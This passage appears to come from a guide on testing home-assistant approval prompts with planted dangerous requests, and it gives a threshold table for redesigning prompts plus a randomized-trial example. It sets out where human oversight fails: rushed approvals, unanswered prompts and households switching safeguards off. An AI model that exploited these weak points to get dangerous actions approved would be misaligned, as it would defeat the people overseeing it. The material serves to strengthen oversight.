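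Rare tests spread over many homes reduce this problem. They also use less of each household's attention, which *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats as a limited resource. The first test in each home gives the least biased estimate, since people may be more suspicious afterwards. The platform can compare how many tested and untested households later turn their prompts off to see whether testing leads people to do so.

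### Signs that a prompt needs a redesign

The thresholds in this table are judgments, not research findings. They suit dangerous actions such as starting a heater, and a lamp maker could reasonably choose looser ones.

| Sign | Suggested threshold | First response |
|---|---|---|
| People approve planted dangerous requests | Catch rate below 50% | If *d′* is below 1, make the danger clearer, otherwise cut nuisance prompts |
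| The catch rate falls over time | 10 points below its level at launch | Ask less often, or change the prompt's appearance |
| Households remove the safeguard | More than 10% permanently within three months | Find the legitimate task it obstructs |
| Prompts go unanswered | More than 20% | Change when or where they appear |
| People answer too fast to read | More than half within one second | Run a planted test |
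| People cancel and correct commands | Twice the usual rate for a month | Look for a change in the agent |
| Serious harm follows an approval | One case | Investigate immediately |

A high approval rate is not on the list, because a prompt that works can have one too.

A redesign needs its own test, because sensible safeguards can fail. A US government guide, relying on expert opinion, recommended that hospital software display only one patient's record at a time to prevent mix-ups. Spector and colleagues describe a randomized trial of this rule with 3,356 clinicians and 12.1 million orders. Clinicians limited to one record made no fewer wrong-patient errors than those who could open four. A home platform could randomly assign households to the old or new prompt. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 50% to 60%, it would need about 385 planted tests of each version.
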